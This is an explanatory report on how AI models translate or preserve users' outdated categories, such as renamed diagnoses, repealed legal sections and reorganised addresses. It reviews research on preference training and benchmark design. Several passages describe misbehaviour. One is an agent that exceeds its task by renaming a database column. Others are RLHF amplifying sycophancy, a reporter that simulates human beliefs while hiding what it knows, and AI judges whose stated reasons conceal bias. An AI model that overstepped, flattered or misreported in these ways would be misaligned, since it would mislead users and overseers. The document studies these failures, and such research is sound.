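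A widely used model that modernises users' vocabulary can change millions of letters and essays, whereas a newspaper editor with the same habit affects one newspaper. Brennan found that users also pick up a computer's words, even when it corrects them only in passing. If developers later train models on the resulting text, a contested name such as PMOS could come to look settled because an earlier model used it. This remains a risk rather than a finding, since nobody has measured it for outdated categories. Askell and colleagues share the general concern and want Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

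Doctors in two countries can't compare their patients unless they sort them in the same way. This need for standard terms is a good argument for having the International Classification of Diseases, but it doesn't entitle an assistant to translate users' terms as if it had the authority of the WHO. The people who renamed PCOS consulted patients and professionals first, and critics could publish their objections. A model that silently changes a user's words gives the user no such chance to disagree.

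Keeping a user's vocabulary out of respect does them little good if the old category leads to a bad decision. A man with diabetes who drinks 40 grams of alcohol a day may take "NAFLD" (non-alcoholic fatty liver disease) in his records as a sign that alcohol has nothing to do with his liver. The harm in such cases usually comes from missing information, which the assistant can add in a note without replacing the user's word. A note isn't enough when the result itself has to use the new category, as with an address label, because the postal worker won't see a note left in the chat.

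Patients who know only one name for their condition, old or new, can miss help offered under the other, such as a trial recruiting under the new name. Access to help is therefore more often a reason to give both names than to replace the old one.

An assistant that knows the count of planets has changed and lets a user go on believing the old one is hiding something relevant. Honesty doesn't require a note on an old word when the user has no false belief to correct, though adding one is a courtesy. Silently translating an old term into a current one can still be dishonest, since the user may not realise that the answer is about a different group of people.

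### Checks before changing a user's terms

Whether translating a user's category helps or oversteps depends first on whether it would change the answer. If the advice is the same under both categories, replacing the user's word gains little and may confuse them, so the assistant should keep the word, perhaps with a brief explanation.

The assistant should also keep old categories when they still legally apply, as those in India's old penal code do to a murder committed before July 2024. It may explain how they correspond to current ones, but replacing them would make its answer about the case wrong.

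The replacement for an outdated category may be settled (like ICD-10-CM), official but criticised (like PMOS), or only proposed. If it is only proposed, an assistant that prefers one side's term should at least also give the other side's.

Sometimes the model introduces a replacement category on its own. Suppose a user keeps a diary of what she calls "fog days" and asks an assistant to count them. If it reports the number of "depressive episodes", it has turned her private category into a medical diagnosis that no doctor has made. Her category isn't outdated, because she defines it and still uses it. The assistant should count the fog days as she asked, though it can also ask whether she has talked to a doctor about them.

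Finally, the user should be able to see the change and undo it. This is easy in conversation, because someone who reads "I've taken NAFLD to mean MASLD" can object in the next message. It is harder if the assistant has overwritten a file or sent a form. If the assistant replaces several merged codes with their single successor throughout a database and keeps no copy, nobody can tell which code each record originally had.

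The assistant should keep the user's category when translating it would apply the wrong law or a diagnosis that the model made up, because explaining the change clearly doesn't make it correct. When a category has a settled official successor that changes the answer, the assistant has good reason to translate openly. If the successor is contested and changes the answer, the assistant should give both answers. It needs permission before making a change that would be difficult to undo, however confident it is about the new category.

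### Five requests

The same checks give different results for five ordinary tasks:

| Request | Does the current category change the result? | Does the old scheme bind? | Is the successor official and settled? | Could the user easily notice and undo a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a letter that mentions "my Asperger's" | No | No, but the word is his choice | In DSM-5, yes | Only if the assistant points it out |
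| Code the chart of a current patient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the old code stays visible |
| Transcribe hospital records from the 1950s | Yes, by falsifying them | Yes | It varies by term | Not without the original pages |
| Remove duplicate rows from a database with an old column name | No | Yes, for data collected under the old definition | Often | Not once other programs use the new name |
| Fill in a form that requires the old term | Yes | Yes | Often | Not after submission |

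The assistant should correct the spelling in the man's letter and keep his wording. If the letter is to his sister, the assistant has no reason to mention DSM-5. If he is asking his employer for a quieter desk, a note outside the letter could be useful: "Your company's policy may use the term 'autism spectrum disorder', so you could mention that as well." He can then decide whether to add it. If the assistant changed his wording first and explained afterwards, he would have to restore his own description of himself.

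An assistant should translate outdated codes when it codes a current chart. Suppose an American hospital asks an assistant to code this week's visit, and the patient's problem list still contains 599.72, the old code for microscopic blood in the urine. Insurers require the codes in force on the day of treatment, so they would reject a claim that used the old one. Three codes have replaced it, and to choose among them the assistant has to check whether the doctor recorded any symptoms or a "benign essential" form. If the chart doesn't settle it, the assistant should ask the doctor rather than choose the most common code.

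The coder expects current codes, so this translation doesn't change what the coder asked for. The assistant should still show the old code next to the new one and explain its choice, because another coder may need to check it. It should leave the doctor's notes as they are, because the assignment was to code the visit and the notes are evidence for the code.

The assistant should copy every diagnosis in the 1950s records as written. The first edition of the DSM, published in 1952, included "schizophrenic reaction, childhood type", and doctors applied it to some children who would now be diagnosed with autism. If the assistant changed this to "autism", it would be guessing about each child, and a historian's later count of the diagnoses would rely on those guesses. Changing it to "schizophrenia" could mislead readers who know only the modern meaning.

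A model could also make such changes by accident. If a word in an old medical record is smudged, the model might supply the modern term, much as models guessed "allowlist" for a hidden "whitelist". The assistant should therefore mark the word as illegible or uncertain when it can't tell from the page what the word is. Offensive terms, such as "mongolism" for Down's syndrome, belong in the transcript because they are part of the evidence. The archive can add current terms in a separate field to help people search, and a note warning readers about the language. If a patient's granddaughter asks what a diagnosis meant, the assistant should explain it in modern terms, since she wants to understand the record and already has an accurate copy.

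Renaming a database column is the clearest example of overreach. A researcher asks an agent, meaning a model that can carry out actions on a computer, to remove duplicate rows from a table of patients. The agent also renames the column "nafld_status" to "masld_status". The new name is current, but the researcher's other programs use the old one and stop working. The new name also mislabels the data, because doctors filled in that column under the definition of NAFLD and nobody has checked whether each patient has one of the risk factors that MASLD requires.

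OpenAI's guidance on side effects covers this kind of mistake, and tells models to weigh whether an action is irreversible, out of proportion to the task or likely to surprise the user unpleasantly. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Renaming a column is far less drastic, but it also goes beyond the task. According to Mowshowitz, the October version lets users override the rule on side effects, so the researcher could authorise the agent to modernise column names. It also requires models to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, so the agent shouldn't assume that an untidy database is only for practice.

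A better agent would remove the duplicates, leave the column alone and add a note to its report: "The column 'nafld_status' uses a name that doctors replaced in 2023. I haven't changed it. I could add a separate column for MASLD if you have the data on risk factors." The researcher would need a few seconds to read this, while a rename she didn't know about could take up days of her time.

When filling in a form, the assistant may have to translate a new term into an old one. Suppose a woman was diagnosed with PMOS in August 2026 and asks the assistant to help with an insurer's form that lists "polycystic ovary syndrome" but not PMOS. The diagnostic criteria are the same, so the assistant should tick that box and tell her why. If it left the box empty because she has "PMOS, not PCOS", she would fail to disclose a condition she has, and the insurer might later refuse a claim.

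The same approach doesn't work if the form asks about "Asperger's syndrome" and the user was diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder in 2020. The newer category is much wider, so his diagnosis doesn't show whether he would have met the older definition. The assistant should ask whether his doctor ever specified Asperger's and, if not, put the actual diagnosis in the space for other conditions. If the form has no such space and won't accept a blank, an agent should stop and tell him, so that he can ask the organisation what it means by the old term. Microsoft's draft code would likewise have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

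## Training a model to translate faithfully

Preference training teaches a model to give the kind of answer that raters choose, and this can go wrong in two ways when a question contains an outdated category. Raters who learned the old category may prefer answers that agree with it, while others may prefer the answer that sounds most current.

### When raters prefer agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers raters would prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this can magnify a bias. In an idealised version of the process, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

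old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards. Suppose a model accepts an outdated premise in 40% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than corrections. With β set to 1, the share rises to (0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%. If corrections score one point higher instead, it falls to about 20%.

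The team tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

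Human raters' preference for answers that agree with the user looks weaker in recent work than in earlier work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching a user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose in a dataset from Anthropic, although raters also rewarded truthfulness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers with how often they chose the less agreeable one. They chose the more agreeable answer more often, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

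Some worrying cases don't show up in the averages. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of raters and instructions may therefore matter more than any general human preference for flattery.

Developers also use AI models as raters, and these too can encourage a model to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down.

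None of these studies measured whether raters reward answers that use their own outdated terms. The idea that they do is an inference from how raters treat beliefs, and it is more plausible for a mistaken assumption, such as there being nine planets, than for a harmless old name. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that raters may favour a wrong answer because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. Using different people may help less with outdated categories, because people who went to school in the same decade learned the same ones.

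### When raters prefer whatever sounds current

The evidence for the opposite bias comes mainly from AI judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models pairs of answers, with one answer labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the text. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer marked as new. On creative writing, where a date is little guide to quality, it moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Most of the judges never mentioned the dates when they explained their choices, so a developer who read only the explanations would miss the bias.

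Search systems show a similar effect. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. The average publication year of the top ten passages moved forward by up to 4.78 years. Larger models were less affected, but all seven showed the effect.

Training may also favor official new names such as "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease" because they sound technical. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a large set of human choices used to train reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on such choices favored jargon much more strongly, and disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon.

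No experiment here shows that human raters prefer a new category because it is new. Dating an answer 1950 is also a different cue from using an old term in it, and an old date can be a fair reason to distrust medical advice. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with AI judges to make a model agree less with users could reward over-translation.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would return the share to 40%, undoing the harm of preference training but not correcting the model's original errors. They proved that this is the smallest correction that works in their idealised setting, but have not tested it in training. The method also needs a detector that can distinguish false beliefs from old names such as "PCOS".

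### When the training data fit two different behaviours

Even skilled raters cannot grade an answer correctly if they lack the category it depends on. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft internally. The developers train another part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

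People can grade the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Two kinds of reporter could answer all of these questions correctly. A *direct translator* finds the relevant information in the predictor and puts it in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers whenever the person is right, so people can't tell from the training data which one they have trained.

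The same thing could happen with liver disease. Before 2023, doctors had no name for MetALD, the combination of metabolic risk factors and fairly heavy drinking. Suppose a hospital trained a model in 2022 that learned to recognise this combination from blood tests. The developers ask the reporter whether each patient's disease is "non-alcoholic" and mark its answers against the doctors' opinions, which depend on what patients say about their drinking.

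| Patient | Direct translator | Human simulator | Doctors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't drink and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinks 100 grams of alcohol a day and says so | No | No | No |
| Drinks 40 grams a day but denies it | No | Yes | Yes |

If every patient in the training data tells the truth, both reporters score 100%. If two in every hundred hide their drinking, the human simulator still scores 100% while the direct translator scores 98%, so training favours the simulator.

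Even the translator's "No" isn't a faithful translation, because the doctors would take it to mean that alcohol alone explains the disease. The reporter would have to say, "Alcohol and metabolic risk factors both contribute, and neither of your two categories covers that." It can't learn to give that kind of answer from training on yes-or-no answers.

### Proposals for getting the translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined ways to make training favour the direct translator. For each one, they looked for a conceivable case where it would fail.

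| Proposal | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simpler reporters | A simulation of a person seems complicated | Translation may be more complicated still if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours |
| Prefer faster reporters | A simulator has to reproduce human reasoning, while a translator can look up what the predictor has worked out | A rough simulation may be faster than a difficult translation |
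| Penalise reliance on the predicted video | A simulator needs to know what the person would see | It may reconstruct the video from other information |
| Require answers to be consistent | Errors may contradict one another | A person's false beliefs can be consistent |
| Use AI to help people understand more | Better-informed raters make fewer mistakes | The predictor may still know things that people can't learn in time |

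These counterexamples show that no proposal works in every case, but they don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center awarded $274,000 in prizes for further ideas, none of which solved the worst case.

Later experiments tried to read a model's knowledge directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern of internal activity that behaves like truth, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The method needs no human answers, so it can't copy errors from them. But consistent false beliefs pass the same test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added a fictional character's opinion to the text and found that the method could pick up that opinion instead of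 the truth.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) had more success using human answers to easy questions. The team trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' internal activity. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. So a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a probe can often find it. But the researchers already had words for what they were looking for. A probe for "non-alcoholic" would not by itself reveal that the model had divided the patients into three groups.

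### Distinctions without a human name

People can sometimes learn a model's category from examples before anyone names it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept the patterns that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

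Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first. They learned from positions and moves, without definitions of the concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Grandmasters can also check a strange move by playing out what follows, an advantage that medicine often lacks.

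Another approach is to invent a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for concepts they don't share. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. The training examples showed a concept, such as flattery or short answers, and users could then ask for it by using the word.

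The researchers also asked the model what its new word meant, then put the explanation in a prompt in place of the word. If the model behaved the same way, they counted the explanation as accurate. But some explanations that passed used words that people would consider unrelated to the concept. An explanation can therefore produce the right behavior in a model without helping a person understand the concept, so a developer who wants faithful translations also has to test them on people.

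An assistant that misjudges someone's categories may misjudge their values too. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane and colleagues studied systems that infer what people want from what they do. If a man keeps drinking because his records say "non-alcoholic", an assistant that assumes he knows the current categories might conclude that he values wine more than his health and help him choose a bottle.

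Rane and colleagues conclude that aligning concepts has to come before aligning values, but their own method infers both together. Inferring them together seems closer to how people choose categories, since values affect the choice. For example, patients and doctors picked the name PMOS partly because they valued accuracy and wanted to avoid stigma.

### Fine-tuning on contrasts between old and new guidance

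When experts already have the new category, developers can teach it to a model directly. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this with American cancer guidelines in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether each current recommendation was correct. Whenever it answered no, they recorded the answer it gave instead, along with an explanation of the difference. The "old" side of each pair is therefore the model's own answer, which may be a past guideline or simply a mistake.

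They then turned the contrasts into questions in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each, with the same training budget. In the matching format, several patient cases share one list of answers, so the model has to distinguish related recommendations. The other formats present one case at a time. The main test was to correctly stage 1,992 cancer cases under current rules.

| Training format | Cancer staging | Conversations with clinicians (score from 0 to 1) | Older lung cancer test |
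|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.6% | 0.247 | 32.7% |
| Matching | 64.8% | 0.263 | 23.2% |
| Multiple selection | 61.7% | 0.243 | 24.7% |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 0.237 | 28.7% |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 0.253 | 26.8% |

Matching was the most helpful format, both at this model size and at three others. The team also tried methods that edit specific facts inside a model. One reached 63.8% on cancer staging but lowered the score on clinicians' conversations from 0.247 to 0.099, so the model lost much of its general usefulness.

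The apparent failure in the last column mostly reflects an outdated answer key. Only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline, so a model that had learned the current rules lost marks for using them. On liver cancer questions, 92.2% of which were still current, training with the matching format raised the score from 63.1% to 82.1%.

That lower score would be a problem for someone who wanted the old answer, such as a researcher asking how doctors would have staged a tumour in 2018. The training rewarded only current recommendations, and Huang, Quan and colleagues did not test whether the model could still give the earlier answer when asked for it. The staging cases also come only from cancer care.

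### Rewarding the law that fits the date

Training a model on legal questions has to preserve old answers, because repealed law still governs many cases. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for the version of Chinese law that applied at the time of the events. Their system, LegalSearch-R1, can search the web or a database that contains every historical version of 16 major statutes and the dates each provision was in force.

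When the model queries the database, a separate language model extracts any date from the query. The database then discards provisions that were not in force at that time and ranks the rest by how well they match the question. The model reads the results, searches again if necessary and answers. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 otherwise.

The model tries each question several times, and training favours the attempts that beat the average. The strength of the push is

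(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a normalized reward of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The reward isn't directly based on dates, but searches that include the right date succeed more often, so the model learns to include dates. During training, the number of searches with an explicit date rose from about 100 to more than 250.

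In one test case, the model had to decide whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarised one in a dispute over an inheritance from 2001 to 2004. A web search showed that the 2021 Civil Code had changed the rule, and the database returned the earlier Inheritance Law, under which the notarised will prevailed. The model correctly applied the earlier law, while the comparison systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

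LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 out of 100 on seven legal tasks, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 50.6 without search. Nearly all of that lead came from one task, reciting the text of a provision as it stood in a given year, where LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3. On the other six tasks they averaged 49.1 and 48.4. This is strong evidence that a database with dates helps, but weaker evidence that training improved legal judgment.

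More than half of the training questions named a year. Users often don't name one, and the date that decides which law applies may be that of a contract, a missed delivery or a death. A strict date filter can also exclude the right law, because a search limited to 2019 would miss the Civil Code even where the transition rules apply it to earlier events. Fan and colleagues worked only with Chinese law and left court decisions out of the database.

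### Checking the premise before answering

Prompting a model takes less work than training it. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and ten statements to match each one, such as "I am convinced that..." Three models agreed with and flattered users much more when given statements than when given questions, and did so most when the user sounded certain.

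The team then tried to reduce sycophancy by turning users' statements into questions. In one version, the model restated the user's claim as a question before answering it. In another, a separate model did the rewriting, so the model that answered never saw the original statement. The table gives the team's estimates of sycophancy on a statistical scale, where lower is better.

| What the model did with a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
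|---|---|
| Answered normally | 1.13 |
| Followed an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Restated it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question rewritten by another model | −0.55 |

This should help a user who writes, "I'm sure PCOS means I have cysts." The assistant would restate it as "Does PCOS mean having cysts?" and could then answer no. It wouldn't change "How do I get rid of the cysts in PCOS?", because the instruction leaves questions as they are. The assistant would have to check the assumption as a separate question, such as "Does PCOS involve cysts that need removing?" Dubois and colleagues did not test that step. They also used questions with no single correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the method makes answers more accurate.

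Rewriting a user's message also recasts it, and Dubois and colleagues warn that this could subtly change what the user meant, particularly in medicine and mental health. The version with two models reduced sycophancy most, but the answering model never receives the user's own words. If the first model changes "my Asperger's" to "autism spectrum disorder", the second has no record that the user chose a different name.

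*Pushback in a Haystack* tested starting the answer with "Wait a minute", which leaves the question unchanged. This prefix reduced praise and confirmation of false statements in a test on 500 random requests for each model and language. The paper also found that it makes some models object to true statements as well as false ones. The prefix partly matches how models already behave, since the two Qwen 3.5 models, which objected to false statements more reliably than the others, wrote "wait" in over 95% of their reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

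A prompt can only help a model use what it already knows and can apply. The hints in TALD-Bench and the instruction to prioritise new evidence in ChronoEvo both left large gaps. Prompts suit a model that knows about a change of category but overlooks it. A model that has never learned of the change needs training or a search tool.

### One old term, several purposes

Most of these methods push a model in one direction, towards correction or towards the current answer. A training set for faithful translation would instead use the same old term in requests that need different responses, so that the model has to attend to the user's purpose. For "NAFLD", it might include these:

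| Request | Preferred response | Response to mark as worse |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct the spelling in this letter about my NAFLD." | Keep | Changing the name to MASLD |
| "My doctor wrote NAFLD in 2019. What is it?" | Gloss | Explaining it without mentioning the new name |
| "I have NAFLD, diabetes and never drink. Which new trials could I join?" | Open translation | Searching only for the old name |
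| "I have NAFLD. Is my daily wine all right?" | Ask how much the user drinks | Answering as if the diagnosis were MASLD |
| "How many people in this 2015 study had NAFLD?" | Keep | Applying the 2023 definition |

Each request needs a pair of answers that differ only in how they treat the category. Otherwise the model may learn that raters prefer longer or more technical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a related fix on reward models, adding pairs in which the answer with jargon, flattery or another superficial feature was marked as worse. This reduced average disagreement with human raters only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

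The set should also cover every kind of correspondence between old and new categories, from simple renamings to categories with no successor. Legal examples could ask the same question about "section 302" twice, once for an offence committed in May 2024 and once for one in May 2025. Some requests should contain current terms and true assumptions, to teach the model when no change is needed. Others should use a new term when the answer requires the old one, as when a user has to fill in a form that lists "polycystic ovary syndrome" but not PMOS.

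If the training set contained equal numbers of requests that call for keeping, glossing, open translation and asking, a model that always responded the same way would be right only a quarter of the time. Real requests won't divide so evenly, so developers would need to check that training on a balanced set doesn't make the model ask too many questions about ordinary requests.

Researchers have tried several parts of this approach separately. Huang, Quan and colleagues trained models on contrasts with current guidance, Fan and colleagues on questions with dates, and Bharadwaj and colleagues on matched pairs of answers. None of them varied the user's purpose while keeping the old term fixed, or rewarded a model for disclosing what a translation had changed.

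The training labels are the hardest part to get right. An ordinary rater who believes that "NAFLD" rules out a role for alcohol may prefer the answer that lets the user keep drinking. For such requests, developers should use specialists and independent evidence, such as a blood test for recent drinking, to determine the preferred answer. In the terms of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, this would penalise a model that simulates an ordinary rater, but not one that simulates a specialist.

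## Testing whether a model translates faithfully

A developer who trains a model on outdated categories needs a separate test to check whether the training worked. The test has to include questions that call for the old category, because a model that always updates its terms will get the rest right even if it ignores what the user asked.

### Four kinds of question

How a model should respond depends on whether the user's term is outdated and whether the old classification either governs the question or is the one the user wants. These two conditions give four possible cases.

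Abetting a crime by more than ten people is a good example because the maximum sentence for it has changed. In July 2024, section 57 of India's new penal code (the BNS) replaced section 117 of the old one (the IPC) and raised the maximum from three years to seven. The four prompts below differ only in the section and the date.

| User's term | Governing classification | Prompt | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
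| Outdated | Old | "What is the maximum sentence under IPC section 117 for urging fifty people to commit a crime in May 2024?" | "Three years." A note on the new section is optional. |
| Outdated | Current | "What is the maximum sentence under IPC section 117 for urging fifty people to commit a crime in May 2025?" | "Seven years, under section 57 of the BNS, which replaced section 117 in July 2024." |
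| Current | Old | "What is the maximum sentence under BNS section 57 for urging fifty people to commit a crime in May 2024?" | "Three years, because section 117 of the old IPC still governs offences from before July 2024." |
| Current | Current | "What is the maximum sentence under BNS section 57 for urging fifty people to commit a crime in May 2025?" | "Seven years." |

Only a model that takes the date into account gets all four prompts right. A model that always applies the current law gets the second and fourth right, one that always applies the old law gets the first and third, and one that always follows the user's term gets the first and fourth.

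The third cell is easy to leave out because a test of outdated categories usually starts from outdated terms. But people do meet this situation, as with the insurer's form that lists PCOS but not PMOS. The test should also include requests where the user wants the old category even though no rule imposes it, such as counting the people with NAFLD in a 2015 study.

Phan and Nguyen ran a test close to the first cell. They asked 11 models about old Vietnamese addresses "as of January 2025", before the reform. Nine models gave the old province alone in at least 88% of their answers, but GPT-6-Luna and HY4 did so in only 45% to 46%.

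Their benchmark also includes places that the reform didn't change. Seven small models that had no information about the reform answered 73% to 91% of the questions correctly when neither the ward nor the province had changed, and at most 1% when both had. A test with only unchanged places would have made these models seem up to date, although they may only have repeated the names in the questions.

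A prompt can also reveal the answer. MiniMax-M3 never gave the new province for an old address when asked plainly, but it did 43% of the time when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. It had probably guessed which neighbouring province had absorbed the old one. Adding only a date hardly helped models that didn't know about the reorganisation, so dates are safer cues. Phan and Nguyen also found 779 questions that contained the new ward's name, which a model could copy, and excluded them when comparing changed and unchanged places.

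Each prompt should have two versions, one where the old term comes from the user and one where it comes from a document. Kumar and Chopra also recommend testing deference to users and to sources separately.

### Five separate scores

A single mark for each answer would hide the reason it failed. Five scores cover the main ways a translation can go wrong:

- *Over-translation* is the share of questions calling for the old category in which the model applies the current one.
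- *Under-translation* is the share of questions calling for the current category in which the model applies the old one.
- *Disclosure* is the share of answers with changed categories that tell the user about the change.
- *Preservation* is the share of answers that address what the user asked, about the same people, place and period.
- *Consequences* is the share of answers in the current category that also apply the rules and conditions that come with it.

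For the first two, lower is better. Here is how four bad answers to the second prompt, about IPC section 117 and May 2025, would fare:

| Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Three years." | Under-translation |
| "Seven years." | No disclosure |
| "Section 117 is now section 57 of the BNS. The maximum is three years." | The new sentence is missing |
| "Section 57 of the BNS replaced section 117 in July 2024." | It doesn't answer the question |

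A scorer also needs a rule for answers that mention both categories. In their main measure, Phan and Nguyen counted an answer as correct only if it gave the new province alone, so Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on plain questions about old addresses. But in 70% of its answers, it gave the old province and then added the change. Those answers are glosses, and they are much more useful to someone posting a parcel than the old name alone. Phan and Nguyen therefore recommend also reporting how often the new name comes first and how often the old one appears alone.

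When a model under-translates, the developer needs to know whether it lacked the new rule or failed to apply it. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, which 28 models answered first from memory and then with the text of the rule. In 791 cases a model got a question wrong at least once, and in 684 of those it was wrong from memory but right with the rule. On one vaccine question, all 28 models were wrong from memory, and 25 of them gave an earlier Australian rule. All 28 were right with the current text. For failures like these, a search tool is more promising than training in reasoning.

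### How an average can hide the failure

Suppose a test has 950 questions that call for the current category and 50 that call for the old one. One model always uses the current category. Another checks which category applies but makes some mistakes. Assume that neither model's accuracy depends on whether the user's own term is old or new.

| Model | Current category is right | Old category is right | Plain average | Balanced average | Worst cell |
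|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always updates | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Checks which applies | 90% | 80% | 89.5% | 85% | 80% |

The plain average counts every question equally, so the model that always updates ranks first. The balanced average gives each cell the same weight, which reverses the order. The score for the worst cell shows most clearly that always updating fails everyone who needs the old category.

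A plain average is still the best estimate of how often users will get a right answer, if the test has the same mix of questions as real use, but it doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. The balanced average can also hide a weakness. A model that scores 100% on one group of cases and 70% on the other gets the same 85% as one that scores 90% and 80%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Chinese law by reporting old-law and new-law cases separately.

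The worst cell's score is also the figure most affected by chance. If a model's true score is 80% in all four cells and each cell has only 20 questions, the lowest of the four results will average about 71%. With 200 questions per cell, it will average about 77%. Repeating the questions helps show how stable the answers are. When Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 80 questions about old addresses three times, its answers fell into the same category all three times for only 56% of the questions.

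### Required and forbidden facts

A scorer can mark free-text answers by checking for facts that must appear and claims that must not. A public set of 500 questions about Indian law, completed in July 2026, works this way. One question asks for the current punishment for murder. The answer must mention section 103 of the BNS and "death or imprisonment for life", and it must not present IPC section 302 as current law. This method allows different wordings and catches an answer that gives the new section but also presents the old one as current.

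A forbidden fact can be correct for an older event, which is a weakness of this test. Another question is, "Someone secretly filmed a woman in a changing room. What offence is this?" The answer must mention section 77 of the BNS and must not present IPC section 354C as current law. But the question gives no date. If the filming took place in May 2024, section 354C governs it, and a correct answer that cited only that section would lose marks. An answer that explained both possibilities should pass, but a program that only searched for "354C" would reject it.

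The same set does include a question on whether the BNS applies to offences committed before July 2024. This question tests whether a model knows the rule, but not whether it applies the rule to a case.

A better key would record the period in which each fact holds. The test could then ask the same question with two dates and swap the required and forbidden answers. For the crowd in May 2024, "three years" would be required and "seven years" forbidden as the applicable maximum, and the reverse would hold for May 2025. The key should also require the model to tell the user when a section number has changed. Otherwise a model that answers a question about section 302 with only "section 103" gets full marks.

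Answer keys also go out of date. One of Epstein's questions asked how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after rheumatic fever that did not affect the heart. The key, from a 2017 review, gave ten years or until age 21. The Australian guideline had shortened the minimum to five years in 2020, so the test marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and eight right for giving the old one. Epstein later corrected the key. A program checks that each question's supporting quotation still appears in its source, but a review can stay online unchanged after a new guideline replaces its advice, so someone also has to look for newer guidance.

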